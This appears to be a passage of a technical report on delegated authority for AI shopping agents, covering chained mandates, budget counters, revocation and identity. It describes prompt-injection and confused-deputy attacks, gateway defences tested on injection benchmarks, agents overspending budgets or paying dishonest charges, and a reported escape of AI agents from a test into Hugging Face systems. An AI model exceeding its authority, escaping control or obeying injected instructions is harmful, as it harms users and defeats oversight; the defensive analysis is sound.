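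Macaroons also work for whoever holds them. B could forward its own macaroon without adding a condition, and C would then have $350 to spend. A thief who copied C's macaroon could use it too. To reduce this risk, B can add a condition that requires fresh proof from an outside service, such as proof that the request came from C. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a private photo that only logged-in members of a group on another website can open. The photo service doesn't need a list of the members.

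### Signing a further mandate

With public-key signatures, the shop can check the whole chain itself. AP2's mandates use SD-JWT (selective disclosure JSON Web Token), a format that lets an agent hide fields behind hashes. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* already links two mandates for the gold sneakers, an open one and a closed one.

Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, extends this pattern to any number of links. Oliver works at Google, and AP2's sample mandates use the format. In Ana's case, the chain would look like this:

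1. Ana's open mandate contains A's public key.
2. A signs a mandate for B, which contains B's public key and a hash of Ana's mandate.
3. B signs a mandate for C, which contains C's public key and a hash of A's mandate.
4. C signs the closed mandate for the finished wine order.

The shop uses a key it already trusts, from Ana's wallet or A's provider, to check the signature on Ana's mandate. That mandate specifies which key should have signed the next mandate, and so on down to C. Only agent C has to be online, and B can't change what A signed.

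The chain needs hashes as well as signatures because A may use the same key for several customers, including Ana and a man called Ben. Without the hashes, B could take the mandate A signed for Ben's party and attach it to Ana's chain, and each signature would still be valid. The shop can use the hashes to see that A's mandate belongs to Ben's chain.

However, the checks in Oliver's draft establish that the documents belong together, but they don't compare the limits. If B has a $350 limit and signs a mandate giving C a $900 limit, the signatures and hashes will all be correct. The checking software then passes the list of mandates to the shop's program, which has to detect the problem. An issuer or holder can include visible limits on further delegation in a mandate, but the draft doesn't define what those limits should be.

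AP2 doesn't settle this either. It tests a closed mandate against the open one, and it seems natural to extend that test to every open mandate in a chain. But unless the specification requires this, one shop might check all the mandates while another checks only the last.

Similar designs exist outside payments. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the authorization server issues only the first token and ties it to A's key. A can use that key to sign a narrower token for B without going back to the server. Prakash (2026) combines the agents' identities, their narrowing permissions and a record of their actions in a single token that agents can only add to. Before building it, Prakash surveyed eleven categories of earlier work and found no implemented protocol that combined all these features and worked across the main ways agents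 communicate.

### The narrowing rule

Since valid signatures aren't enough, the verifier needs an exact rule for comparing one grant with the next. Let grant *i* have a maximum amount *a*, a set of permitted merchants *M*, a set of permitted goods *G*, an expiry time *t* and a number *d* of further hand-overs it allows. Grant 0 comes from Ana. For every later grant, all of these must hold:

```text
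a(i) <= a(i-1)              no more money
M(i) is a subset of M(i-1)  no new merchants
G(i) is a subset of G(i-1)  no new goods
t(i) <= t(i-1)              no later expiry
0 <= d(i) <= d(i-1) - 1     at least one fewer hand-over left
```

If each grant is at least as narrow as the one before it, the last is at least as narrow as Ana's. The verifier therefore only has to compare each grant with the one before it, but it can't skip any of these comparisons.

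Hassan's draft opens with a problem much like Ana's, in which a car rental company gets a request from an agent that the customer has never dealt with. The draft gives the most detailed version of such a rule so far. Each link in the chain must grant a subset of the previous link's permissions, impose conditions at least as strict and expire no later. A missing condition is treated as a loosened one, so B can't escape a limit by leaving it out. As in AP2, a condition that the verifier doesn't recognise counts as failed.

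Under the draft, unlike the rule above, each verifier sets the longest chain it will accept and rejects anything longer before reading the contents. This protects the shop from checking a chain of 500 agents, but Ana can't limit how many companies handle her order. A field for the number of remaining hand-overs would let her do that.

#### Checking Ana's chain

Suppose Ana lets A hand over work, and lets the next agent do so once more. The grants might be:

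| Grant | Maximum | Merchants | Goods | Expires | Hand-overs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to A | $600 | grocer, wine shop, florist | food, wine, flowers | Saturday 18:00 | 2 |
| A to B | $350 | grocer, wine shop | food, wine | Saturday 12:00 | 1 |
| B to C | $120 | wine shop | wine | Friday 20:00 | 0 |

The verifier compares A's grant to B with Ana's grant to A. The amount falls from $600 to $350, the florist and the flowers are removed, the expiry is six hours earlier, and one fewer hand-over remains, so every field passes. Every field also passes when the verifier compares B's grant to C with A's grant to B. If C orders $110 of wine from the wine shop on Friday at 17:00, the order fits C's grant and the verifier accepts it. C can't bring in a fourth agent because it has no hand-overs left.

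If B instead gave C a maximum of $400, that would exceed the $350 B received. Under Hassan's rules, the verifier would have to reject the whole chain, even if C only tried to spend $110. A verifier that compared only the first and last grants would accept the chain, because $400 is less than Ana's $600.

With a macaroon, the wallet company would instead test the payment against $600, $350 and $400 in turn, so it would accept $110 and refuse $380. Either approach keeps C within the $350. Rejecting the chain also catches an agent that hands out authority it doesn't have, which might be useful to know, but it could spoil Ana's dinner over a harmless error. A verifier that checks only the last grant would ignore B's limit and accept the $380 order.

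The comparison is harder when agents use AP2's option to hide the merchants that aren't involved in a purchase. The shop needs to see both lists to confirm that B added no merchants, and it can't match the hidden entries by their hashes because each agent's list adds its own random data to them. The shop can still confirm that its own name appears in all three lists, which is enough to check this order. Testing the order against every grant therefore fits AP2 better than comparing the grants.

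The rule also applies to each path through the chain separately. B could give C authority to spend $350 and give a second wine agent authority to spend another $350, and both delegations would satisfy the rule. Someone has to track the total to keep it within B's limit.

### Why purposes can't be narrowed this way

The rule works because any two programs will get the same result when they compare 120 with 350. Some limits that look simple can't be compared as reliably. Hassan's draft rejects periods given in months, because months differ in length and a verifier couldn't always determine whether "one month" was shorter than "30 days".

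Purposes are much harder to compare. Suppose A tells B to buy "food and drink for a steak dinner", and B tells C to buy "a wine that will impress the guests". A good Bordeaux fits both descriptions. An expensive Sauternes might impress the guests but go badly with the steak, and a case of beer would suit the dinner but not impress the guests. Neither purpose contains the other, so neither is narrower.

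The shop could use a language model to check whether B's wording stays within A's. But another shop's model might give a different result, so the same chain would be valid at one shop and invalid at the other. B also writes the text that the model would check, and could word it to get a favorable result.

Hassan avoids this by comparing permissions only as exact strings of characters. With any more complex matching, one verifier might accept a chain that another rejects. As a result, "red wine" doesn't count as part of "wine". If B might want to limit C to red, Ana's grant to A and A's grant to B must both list "red wine" as a separate item.

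*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) includes a hash of the user's original instruction in every credential. Anyone who has the instruction can then confirm that it is the one Ana gave. This would help in a dispute over what she asked for, but it doesn't show whether the wine suits her dinner.

Kasselman and colleagues expect software to translate a task into specific access requests before the agent asks for authority, but they don't specify how. In a chain of agents, this translation happens at every step. It is probably sensible to send C Ana's own words as guidance and rely on the amounts, lists and dates as limits. C can then see that the wine is for a steak dinner, although nothing forces it to choose a suitable one.

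Ibrahim and Li (2026), both at Huawei, object to fixed tokens more generally in *Overlaying Governance*. Agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance, so a token may not cover what an agent reasonably needs to do later. They propose evaluating an agent's authority when it acts, rather than fixing that authority when the token is issued.

Ibrahim and Li's system keeps a graph of relationships among users, agents and resources. A link might record that Ana delegated to agent A, with a condition such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". When an agent requests something, the system follows the links and checks their conditions then. An organisation can add these links on top of its existing access rules, and both must permit the request. The system also limits which resources an agent can reach, so the organisation doesn't have to list every action. In one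 example, an agent can edit proposals but not budgets.

This could work well inside a company that already has such a graph. But Ana's chain crosses three companies and a shop, and they would all have to agree on who runs the graph and ask that operator before each purchase. A program would also still have to be able to evaluate the conditions, so "impress the guests" would be just as hard to enforce.

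### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse valid authority without being dishonest. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its permissions to do something that person isn't allowed to do.

Suppose B arranges food and drink for hundreds of customers and holds a mandate for each of them. Another agent, D, which has no authority from Ana, asks B to add wine to Ana's order and deliver it to a different address. If B looks up Ana's mandate and signs the order, the shop will find a valid chain, and the amount, merchant, goods and time may all be within B's limits. But B has wrongly used Ana's authority for a request that came from someone else.

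Key binding reduces this risk if B requires every requester to present its own grant. D would have to show B a mandate for Ana's dinner and sign a fresh message with the key named in that mandate. D has no such mandate, and it could not use a stolen copy of C's without C's private key. When C makes a request, B can then act under C's $120 grant without using the rest of its own authority.

Grants for a single transaction limit the loss from a mistake. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and reuses it with a larger amount. They recommend that a service swap the access token for a transaction token before passing a request among its internal programs. A transaction token can fix details such as the amount, and it doesn't work if anyone changes them or tries to use it for another purchase. AP2's closed mandates give similar protection at the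 shop, because each is tied to one signed order. Ana's grant could also specify a delivery address, which would stop D's order even if B were fooled by it.

Proofs also need to be tied to a particular use. A program might accidentally send a proof of identity to an impostor, who could then present it elsewhere. Birgisson and colleagues prevent this by having the program bind each outside proof to its macaroon before sending both, so that the proof doesn't work with any other macaroon.

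These measures work less well against prompt injection, because the request then comes from B, which has the right key. Keeping credentials away from the language model doesn't solve this, since the model can still make the surrounding code use them. Kasselman and colleagues also prohibit an agent from treating a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The agent has to turn the confirmation into an approval from the authorization server, perhaps through a notification on the user's phone. Otherwise B might accept a message from anyone claiming that Ana had agreed.

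### The 2026 drafts and their standing

RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF approved it after public review. The newer documents on agent delegation are internet drafts, which the IETF has not approved. A draft expires within six months unless its authors replace it, and the IETF tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. An individual draft is a proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. Several of these drafts name the OAuth working group at the top, but that doesn't mean the group supports them.

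Some of the drafts are mainly meant to improve the record of who took part. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but doesn't define how different systems should preserve and check them over several exchanges. They offer six sets of rules, which vary in how much of the chain a service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give the actor field the same structure in different kinds of token, so that a service doesn't have to interpret each one separately.

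The following are all individual drafts:

| Draft | Date | What it adds | Stated expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakung | March 2026 | Narrower credentials for each sub-agent, with a depth counter and a hash of the user's instruction | 27 September 2026 |
| Oliver | April 2026 | Chained mandates that hide some fields | 23 October 2026 |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | A common structure for naming actors | 1 November 2026 |
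| Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | Rules for preserving and checking the list of actors | 17 December 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Advice on combining existing standards, with no new protocol | 7 January 2027 |
| Li and colleagues | July 2026 | Narrower tokens that agents sign without contacting the server | 25 January 2027 |
| Hassan | September 2026 | Rules for comparing every link in a chain | 6 March 2027 |

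By early December, three of these expiry dates had passed, including the one on Oliver's draft, whose format AP2's samples rely on. No newer version of that draft seems to have appeared. An expired draft can still be useful, and its author can revive it, but a shop that builds on one has no assurance that the format will stay the same.

Two other drafts overlap with these. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) aims to preserve the user's original intent at each hand-over while limiting what the next agent may do. An earlier version, *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), added a detailed delegation history to the token alongside the actor field. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) combines existing OAuth standards so that agents don't hold the underlying tokens.

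Some of the drafts could be used together because they cover different parts of the problem. Hassan's rules for comparing links don't depend on a particular credential format, so a shop could in principle apply them to a chain of mandates in Oliver's format. This would add the comparison that Oliver's checks lack, but someone would first have to define how AP2's conditions correspond to Hassan's, and nobody appears to have done so.

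## Keeping the whole chain within one budget and withdrawing authority

Even if a verifier compares every link in a chain, A can hand out more money than Ana gave it. Suppose Ana's $600 also covers hiring a table and chairs, and A passes that job to D, this time an honest agent that arranges furniture hire. A gives B and D a limit of $350 each. Each limit is below $600, so both chains satisfy the narrowing rule, yet B and D can spend $700 between them.

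Neither seller can notice this, because the wine shop sees only the chain from Ana through A and B to C, and the furniture company sees only the one from Ana through A to D. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proves that the problem is general. If two agents share a budget of 10 and nothing has been spent, each can make a payment of 6 that is valid on its own, for a total of 12. More checking between the agents doesn't help if none of them can see the total.

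A single agent can also overspend in this way. C could place two $110 orders for wine, and each would pass a check against its $120 limit unless the check also counted the other. *AIP* (2026), Prakash's design for a token that agents can only add to, treats the budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. The verifier checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't add up what the agent has spent. Agents record their actual costs for a later audit, and the software that runs them has to enforce the total.

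Ana therefore needs a limit on the sum as well as on each branch. Let *a(i)* be the total that the holder of grant *i* may spend or pass on, and *s(i)* the amount it spends itself:

```text
s(i) + (sum of a(c) for every grant c made from i) <= a(i)
```

If every grant follows this rule and each agent stays within its own total, spending can't exceed Ana's $600. A's two $350 grants break the rule because they total $700.

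The rule is stricter than necessary. Ana has no reason to mind if A hands out $700 in limits, as long as the agents spend no more than $600 in total.

### Three ways to share $600

Suppose B needs $290 ($180 for food and $110 for wine) and D needs $280 for furniture. The total is $570, which Ana can afford.

A could divide the budget in advance, giving B $350 and D the remaining $250. D then couldn't hire the furniture, even though B would have $60 left over. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for coordinating AI agents, divides budgets this way, subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from that of the agent above it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving a sub-agent minus $50, but the next version fixed this.

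*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) uses the programming language Rust to make software reject attempts to spend the same allowance twice. It also collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, though these were for computing costs rather than shopping. A program that retries a failed task for a few cents each time can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection contains only overruns, so it can't show how common they are. Khan's method works inside one program, but across several companies A could still sign two $350 grants, so Ana would have to trust A's arithmetic or have someone else record the shares.

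The second remedy is a shared counter, which Ana's wallet company could run:

1. Before C pays for the wine, it asks the wallet company to reserve $110.
2. The company checks whether this would take total spending and reservations above C's $120, B's $350 or Ana's $600.
3. If the amount fits all three limits, the company records the reservation and lets the payment proceed.
4. When the payment goes through, the company counts the $110 as spent. If it has proof that the payment failed, it releases the money.

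The company has to handle steps 2 and 3 as a single operation. Otherwise, if B asked for $340 and D asked for $280 at the same moment, the company could find $600 available for each and approve both. Reserving the money for one request makes the company refuse the other.

A shared counter lets A give both agents a $350 limit without risking $700. But the money goes to whichever agent spends first, so if B spends its full $350, D can't hire $280 of furniture. No purchase can go through while the counter is offline, and its operator sees all the payments. The added outage risk and loss of privacy are small if Ana uses one card, because her wallet company already sees the amounts and payees and, under AP2, has to respond before a payment. They are larger if she spreads the dinner over cards from several companies.

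Third, the wallet company could issue single-use payment credentials. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, uses tokens that expire after 300 seconds. In a small test, it blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token, taking about 135 milliseconds each. It rejected invalid tokens in about 20 milliseconds because it checks the signature before consulting its database.

Single-use credentials don't by themselves limit the total. If the wallet company issues six credentials for $120 each, it has authorized $720. To limit the total, it can issue a fixed set at the start, which divides the budget in advance, or issue credentials on request and keep a shared count. The main advantage of single-use credentials is that a thief can't use one repeatedly. They are awkward for purchases with several payments, such as furniture hire with a deposit now and the balance on collection.

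| Method | B's $290 and D's $280 | Unused money | Delay | Privacy | If the operator goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide in advance, $350 and $250 | D's order fails | B's spare $60 is unavailable to D | No check of a shared total | Nobody has to see every purchase | No shared operator needed |
| Shared counter | Both succeed | Reservations tie up money temporarily | One check per purchase | The operator sees every payment | All purchases stop |
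| Single-use credentials, issued on request | Both succeed | Any excess on a credential stays tied up until payment or expiry | One request per purchase | The issuer sees every payment | All new purchases stop |

For Ana's dinner, a shared counter at the wallet company seems the best choice, perhaps with single-use credentials on top. Dividing the money makes more sense if the agents have to work without a common payment company.

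### AP2's budgets and the rule against reuse

AP2 lets the user set a total budget in an open payment mandate, and a recurrence condition that allows the agent to reuse the mandate. The agent might make purchases on demand or once a month, up to a maximum number of times. To check a new payment, the credential provider has to add it to the amounts already approved under the same mandate. If the payment network receives the mandate, it has to make the same check.

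A credential provider's count is complete only if every payment goes through that provider, so Ana would be wise to restrict the mandate to one card, as AP2 allows.

The budget and recurrence rules still need work. The budget rule requires the checker to add each approved amount, but does not require it to subtract refunds or payments that later fail. The recurrence rule allows a payment if "the current occurrences" do not exceed the maximum, so a developer who counts only earlier payments could allow 13 payments under a mandate meant for 12.

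AP2's budget also works poorly for Ana's dinner. The open payment mandate has to refer to a particular open checkout mandate. If that checkout mandate lists the goods, the agent has to buy the whole list in one order, so it can't buy the food at the grocer and the wine elsewhere. Ana could omit the list and lose control over what the agent buys, or sign separate mandates for each shop and divide the money in advance. AP2 leaves room for a future extension, but according to the specification, whoever designs it would have to prevent duplicate orders.

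For ordinary purchases, AP2 is stricter and forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. Otherwise, the agent could use Ana's permission for one pair of shoes to buy a pair at each of two shops. Read literally, the rule would also stop an agent from making a second monthly payment after the first one succeeded. The recurrence condition is presumably an exception, but the specification should make that explicit.

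The agent is mainly responsible for enforcing this rule on itself, since it stores the receipts and decides whether it can still use the mandate. AP2 recognises the danger of a malicious agent approving several purchases, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists reusing an authorization as a possible goal for an attacker.

AP2's main defence is to prevent the language model from accessing the receipts. The ordinary code that guards the agent's signing key can also refuse to sign a second order while the first is unresolved. This should work if a malicious web page has tricked the model, but not if the agent's provider is dishonest or its code is faulty. The two shops can't detect the problem, since each sees a valid mandate for its own order.

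The credential provider could detect it because the agent needs a payment token for each purchase. But AP2 says only that credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens. Requiring credential providers to do this would close most of the gap if all the payments go through the same provider.

### When the budget is only an instruction

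If nothing outside the agent tracks its spending, the user has to rely on the model to follow its instructions. Evidence suggests that strong models have become good at this, while others still make expensive mistakes.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers haggle with AI sellers over 50 products, including cars, electronics and property. They gave each buyer a budget and told it to reject any price above that amount. They tested nine models at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest level, no deal could suit both sides, so the agents should have walked away.

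The rate at which buyers exceeded their budgets ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It was 2.18% for GPT-4.1 and 2.73% for o3. No buyer exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, but when budgets were generous, some buyers revealed the limit and then paid more than the listed price. These models are old by late 2026. Another AI model judged whether the buyer had accepted each deal, so the lowest rates may partly reflect its mistakes.

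*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that required filling a shopping basket and using coupons. When the user set a maximum, 85% of the results stayed within it. When the user asked for a basket costing "around" a certain amount, only 49% were close enough, and most of the others cost too little. Ana's "no more than $600" is therefore a better instruction than "about $600", but agents still fail to follow it fairly often when the arithmetic is complicated.

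*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, with no payment or budget errors. Results on dishonest charges varied more. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Simple checks would have caught many of the dishonest charges, since repeat charges and prices above the seller's own list accounted for 112 of the 141 scams recorded.

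A better model wouldn't solve the $700 problem, though. B and D could each follow their instructions perfectly and together still exceed Ana's budget, because neither receives information about the other's spending.

### Bounded Agents: limits enforced outside the model

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks every action before it takes effect. At the start of a session, the gateway receives a signed record of what the agents may do and how much of each budget they may use. Each hand-over can only narrow this authority. A sub-agent also inherits the amount already used, so it can't start with a fresh allowance.

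The gateway runs six checks and refuses the action if any of them fails. It establishes who is acting and checks that the action is within the permitted scope and budgets. It also confirms that the request belongs to this task, that any necessary human approval is valid, that it can record the action, and that the action fits the user's declared purpose.

The gateway also prohibits certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and send outside emails might lose the ability to send those emails once it has read a confidential file. This rule catches harm that checking each permission separately would miss. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from an industry group, describes the same weakness, in which an agent that holds several grants of authority may combine them to do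 more than any one of them was meant to allow.

Muruaga's budgets include limits on the number of hand-overs, irreversible actions, computing costs and potential damage. They don't limit total purchases, although similar accounting could work for money. Muruaga proves that an agent can't potentially cause more damage than the agent that appointed it, but the proof covers only one chain at a time. In Ana's case, B's and D's budgets would both account for what A had already spent. But the proof doesn't require D's remaining budget to fall when B later spends, so preventing the $700 failure would still need a counter shared by both branches.

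The evaluation used 3,154 test instances, with some overlap between the two AgentDojo sets:

| Test | Instances | Result with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with 2 to 8 hand-overs | 99 | All produced the expected result |
| InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection attacks | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%; 60.4% of direct attacks still succeeded |
| Agent Security Bench, a collection of attack tools | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
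| AgentDojo, with the attack already in control of the model | 609 | Data theft fell to 0%; destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, testing whether agents still completed their work | 949 | Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
| Muruaga's own attack scenarios | 43 | The gateway blocked 23 of 24 attacks and allowed the 19 legitimate cases |

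The results support keeping the checks outside the model, since the gateway stopped many attacks even after the attacker had taken control. The checks are much weaker against harmful actions that an agent has permission to take, which explains the 60.4%. The protection against data theft also depends on someone listing the dangerous combinations correctly. Removing one pair from the list raised successful data theft in InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the attack scenarios in the last row.

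The one attack that got through split its actions between two sessions. The gateway starts each session with a new history, so it couldn't connect the actions. A spending counter that restarted with each session would have the same weakness. The counter should add up all spending under Ana's grant, however many sessions the agents open.

The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop. This time excludes network communication, which would probably cause most of the delay in a shared counter.

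### Expiry and the cost of a slow withdrawal

If Ana cancels the dinner on Thursday, C can still buy wine and pass every check until its grant expires on Friday at 20:00. The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep working after their purpose has ended.

Expiry is the simplest protection because nobody has to send or receive a message. A short lifetime limits the damage, but C may need to renew its token several times before it finds a suitable wine. Revocation works sooner, provided whoever issues or checks the tokens learns of it. AP2 doesn't appear to define a message for telling shops that a user has withdrawn a mandate.

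Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating the number of actions that can slip through as the rate of activity multiplied by the sum of the token lifetime and the revocation delay. The same calculation works for money, with the remaining budget as an upper limit:

```text
exposure = min(money left,
               spending per minute * (token lifetime + revocation delay))
```

The two times add up because the token issuer might issue a new token just before it learns of the withdrawal. Suppose B has $350 left and spends $30 a minute, and news of the withdrawal takes two minutes to arrive:

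| Token lifetime | Calculation | Most that B can still spend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $30 × 12 = $360 | $350, because that is all B has left |
| 5 minutes | $30 × 7 | $210 |
| 1 minute | $30 × 3 | $90 |
| None; the wallet company checks each payment live | $30 × 2 | $60 |

A shared counter also helps with withdrawing authority. If Ana tells her wallet company to stop, the company can refuse all new reservations, whatever tokens the agents still hold. The two-minute delay might almost disappear, since she would be contacting the company that approves the reservations.

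### Withdrawing one branch

Ana might want to stop only part of the work. If she orders takeaway but still needs the furniture, A can withdraw B's authority and leave D's in place. C should then lose its authority too, because it came from B, but this won't happen automatically if C's provider is never told about the withdrawal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) warns that a sub-agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan.

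The calculation is harder if two agents use the same sub-agent. Suppose B and D both hire E, an agent that books delivery vans:

```text
Ana -> A
A -> B     A -> D
B -> C     B -> E
D -> E
```

When A withdraws its grant to B, B and C lose their authority, but E should still be able to deliver the furniture because it has a valid grant from D. If A instead cancelled everything below B, there would be no van to deliver the furniture.

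Liu and colleagues define the correct result by comparing which agents Ana's authority reaches before and after the withdrawal:

```text
agents to stop = agents reachable before - agents reachable after
```

Suppose A withdraws B's and D's grants together. Withdrawing B's grant alone would stop B and C, while withdrawing D's alone would stop only D. If the software calculates these results separately and combines them, it leaves E active even though E has lost both sources of authority. The software has to remove both grants first and then work out which agents still have authority from Ana. In nearly 40,000 tests on random graphs, combining separate results left at least one agent wrongly active about 21% of the time.

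To see how often agents share helpers, Liu and colleagues recorded 20 runs of each of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building groups of agents. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent.

The next test covered 1,960 withdrawals of single grants. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant gave the correct result 35.7% of the time. Cancelling only the agents visible to one company was correct 49.0% of the time, and it wrongly left an agent active in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have crossed a company boundary. VERA's method was correct every time because its formula defined the correct answer. The workflows were artificial, so the percentages don't show how often real withdrawals would fail.

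A shop or wallet company can check the result from signed records without asking a central server. Each agent's company signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted, which makes it harder to hide the grant D gave E and wrongly stop E. VERA doesn't deliver withdrawal notices, and its result is correct only for the withdrawals the checker has received.

It also doesn't calculate how much E may still spend. If B gave E $40 and D gave it $60, E should have at most $60 after losing B's grant. The wallet company has to keep the two amounts separate and count both against Ana's original $600.

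### Purchases already under way

C might send an order just as Ana withdraws its authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation treats this race as unavoidable, since the two messages can cross on the network. The companies therefore need to agree on when a purchase counts as placed.

With a shared counter, that point could be when the wallet company lets the payment proceed. If Ana's withdrawal arrives first, the company refuses C's request. If C's request arrives first, Ana has to ask the shop to cancel or refund the order. The wallet company may still be able to cancel the payment token if the shop hasn't used it, but it needs a clear answer from the shop or processor before it releases the $110.

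A lost reply causes a similar problem. Suppose the wine shop takes the payment, but its confirmation never reaches C. If the wallet company releases the reservation after a minute, C may order again, and Ana will pay $220 for two orders when she wanted one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the money reserved until there is proof that the purchase went through or had no effect. If nobody can ever establish what happened, the system may write off that part of the budget, but it must not let an agent spend it again.

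This helps protect Ana's bank balance, but her dinner could go without furniture because an unresolved $110 payment could leave too little money for it. C can reduce the risk by giving each purchase a unique reference and reusing it for any retry. In *APEX*, all ten tests of this method returned the original payment token instead of creating a new one. The shop also has to recognise the reference, or it could still send two deliveries.

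Ana may also be unable to withdraw authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation wants systems to consider whether the user is available, temporarily away, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. If she became unresponsive, authority could pass to someone she had chosen in advance. This might be sensible for an agent that manages a person's finances for years, but for a dinner it would mean monitoring Ana's behaviour to protect $600. A mandate that expires on Saturday would protect her with much less intrusion.

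## Tracing a purchase to someone who answers for it

Budgets and expiry dates limit how much Ana can lose, but C can still spend $110 on dessert wine within those limits. If she complains, somebody has to work out how her request for wine to go with steak became an order for Sauternes, and who should answer for it.

A trace can lead to different parties. Ana is the user, whose instruction started the chain. C's provider runs the software and probably has the logs. There may also be a deployer, an organisation that uses an agent in its own business. For example, a wine club might offer C to its members but rent the software from an AI company. The AI company would know which model ran on Friday, and the club would have written C's standing instructions, perhaps including one to favour certain shops. The shop might want to reach Ana about a payment, and Ana might want to reach the club about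 the wine.

Sometimes there is no user to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. There was no customer to trace them to, because OpenAI was running the agents for itself.

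### Linking a key to a name

Anyone can generate a key pair in a moment without giving a name, so the shop can't tell from C's signature alone whether it is dealing with an established company or a swindler.

Someone the shop trusts has to vouch for the link between the key and a name. This usually works as follows:

1. C's provider gives a registrar evidence of who it is, such as company documents.
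2. The registrar sends the provider a random number. The provider signs it with C's private key to show that it controls the key.
3. The registrar signs a statement linking C's public key to the company until a certain date.
4. At checkout, the shop checks C's signature, the registrar's signature and whether the registrar has withdrawn the statement.

The shop learns only what the registrar checked. If the registrar checked company documents, the shop can identify C's provider but not Ana. If a bank checked Ana's passport and vouched for her key, the shop could learn who she is but not who runs C. The statement names whoever controlled the key at registration, so if a thief has used the key since, tracing it will lead to the wrong party.

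Large computer systems often issue a short-lived credential to each running copy of a program. This helps a provider find the right log, since thousands of copies of an agent may be running at once. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the credential authenticates "the container and not the content", so it can't show that C was doing what Ana wanted.

### Who vouches for whom

*Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, a system that traces a purchase to the user. A shop should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permission.

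The proposal extends OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. Ana signs in to an OpenID provider, such as the company that runs her email. She registers A there as her delegate, or A's provider does this automatically when she creates the assistant. She issues a delegation token that authorizes A to do certain tasks. A presents the shop with this token and an ID token about Ana, and the shop can check both with the OpenID provider.

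South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Unless each agent can verify whom the other represents, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name. The same verification could let agents use websites reserved for people, provided each agent acts for a verified person.

The shop still depends on how carefully the OpenID provider checked Ana's identity, and many email companies don't check at all. The delegation token also links her to only one agent, A. For C to use this method, Ana would have to authorize C herself, or the companies would have to combine her token with the chained grants described earlier.

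The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) focuses on organisations instead. It oversees the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company or other legal entity in a public register. A newer digital version, the vLEI, lets an organisation prove its identity and show who may act for it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential, which would record what an AI agent may do, for how much, with whom and until when.

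The paper's example is a company treasury. An approved issuer vouches for the company, and another credential identifies its chief financial officer. The officer issues an agent a mandate credential to exchange currencies up to a set limit. When the agent requests a payment, the payment company follows the credentials back to the company, checks that the mandate is still valid and compares the payment with its limits. The agent never needs the password to the company's account.

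This would reliably identify the organisation that deployed the agent, which matters most in trade between businesses. Ana has no Legal Entity Identifier because she isn't a company, but the three agents' providers could each have one. The credential is still a proposal. GLEIF hasn't decided on its format or whether an agent could pass its mandate to a sub-agent, and payment companies have no standard way to check it. GLEIF also has an interest in making its own identifier the starting point.

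The card networks vouch for agents they have approved. According to GLEIF, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with partners including Cloudflare, Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. The same year, Mastercard launched Agent Pay, which uses what the company calls agentic tokens. Both networks have handled real agent payments since December 2025.

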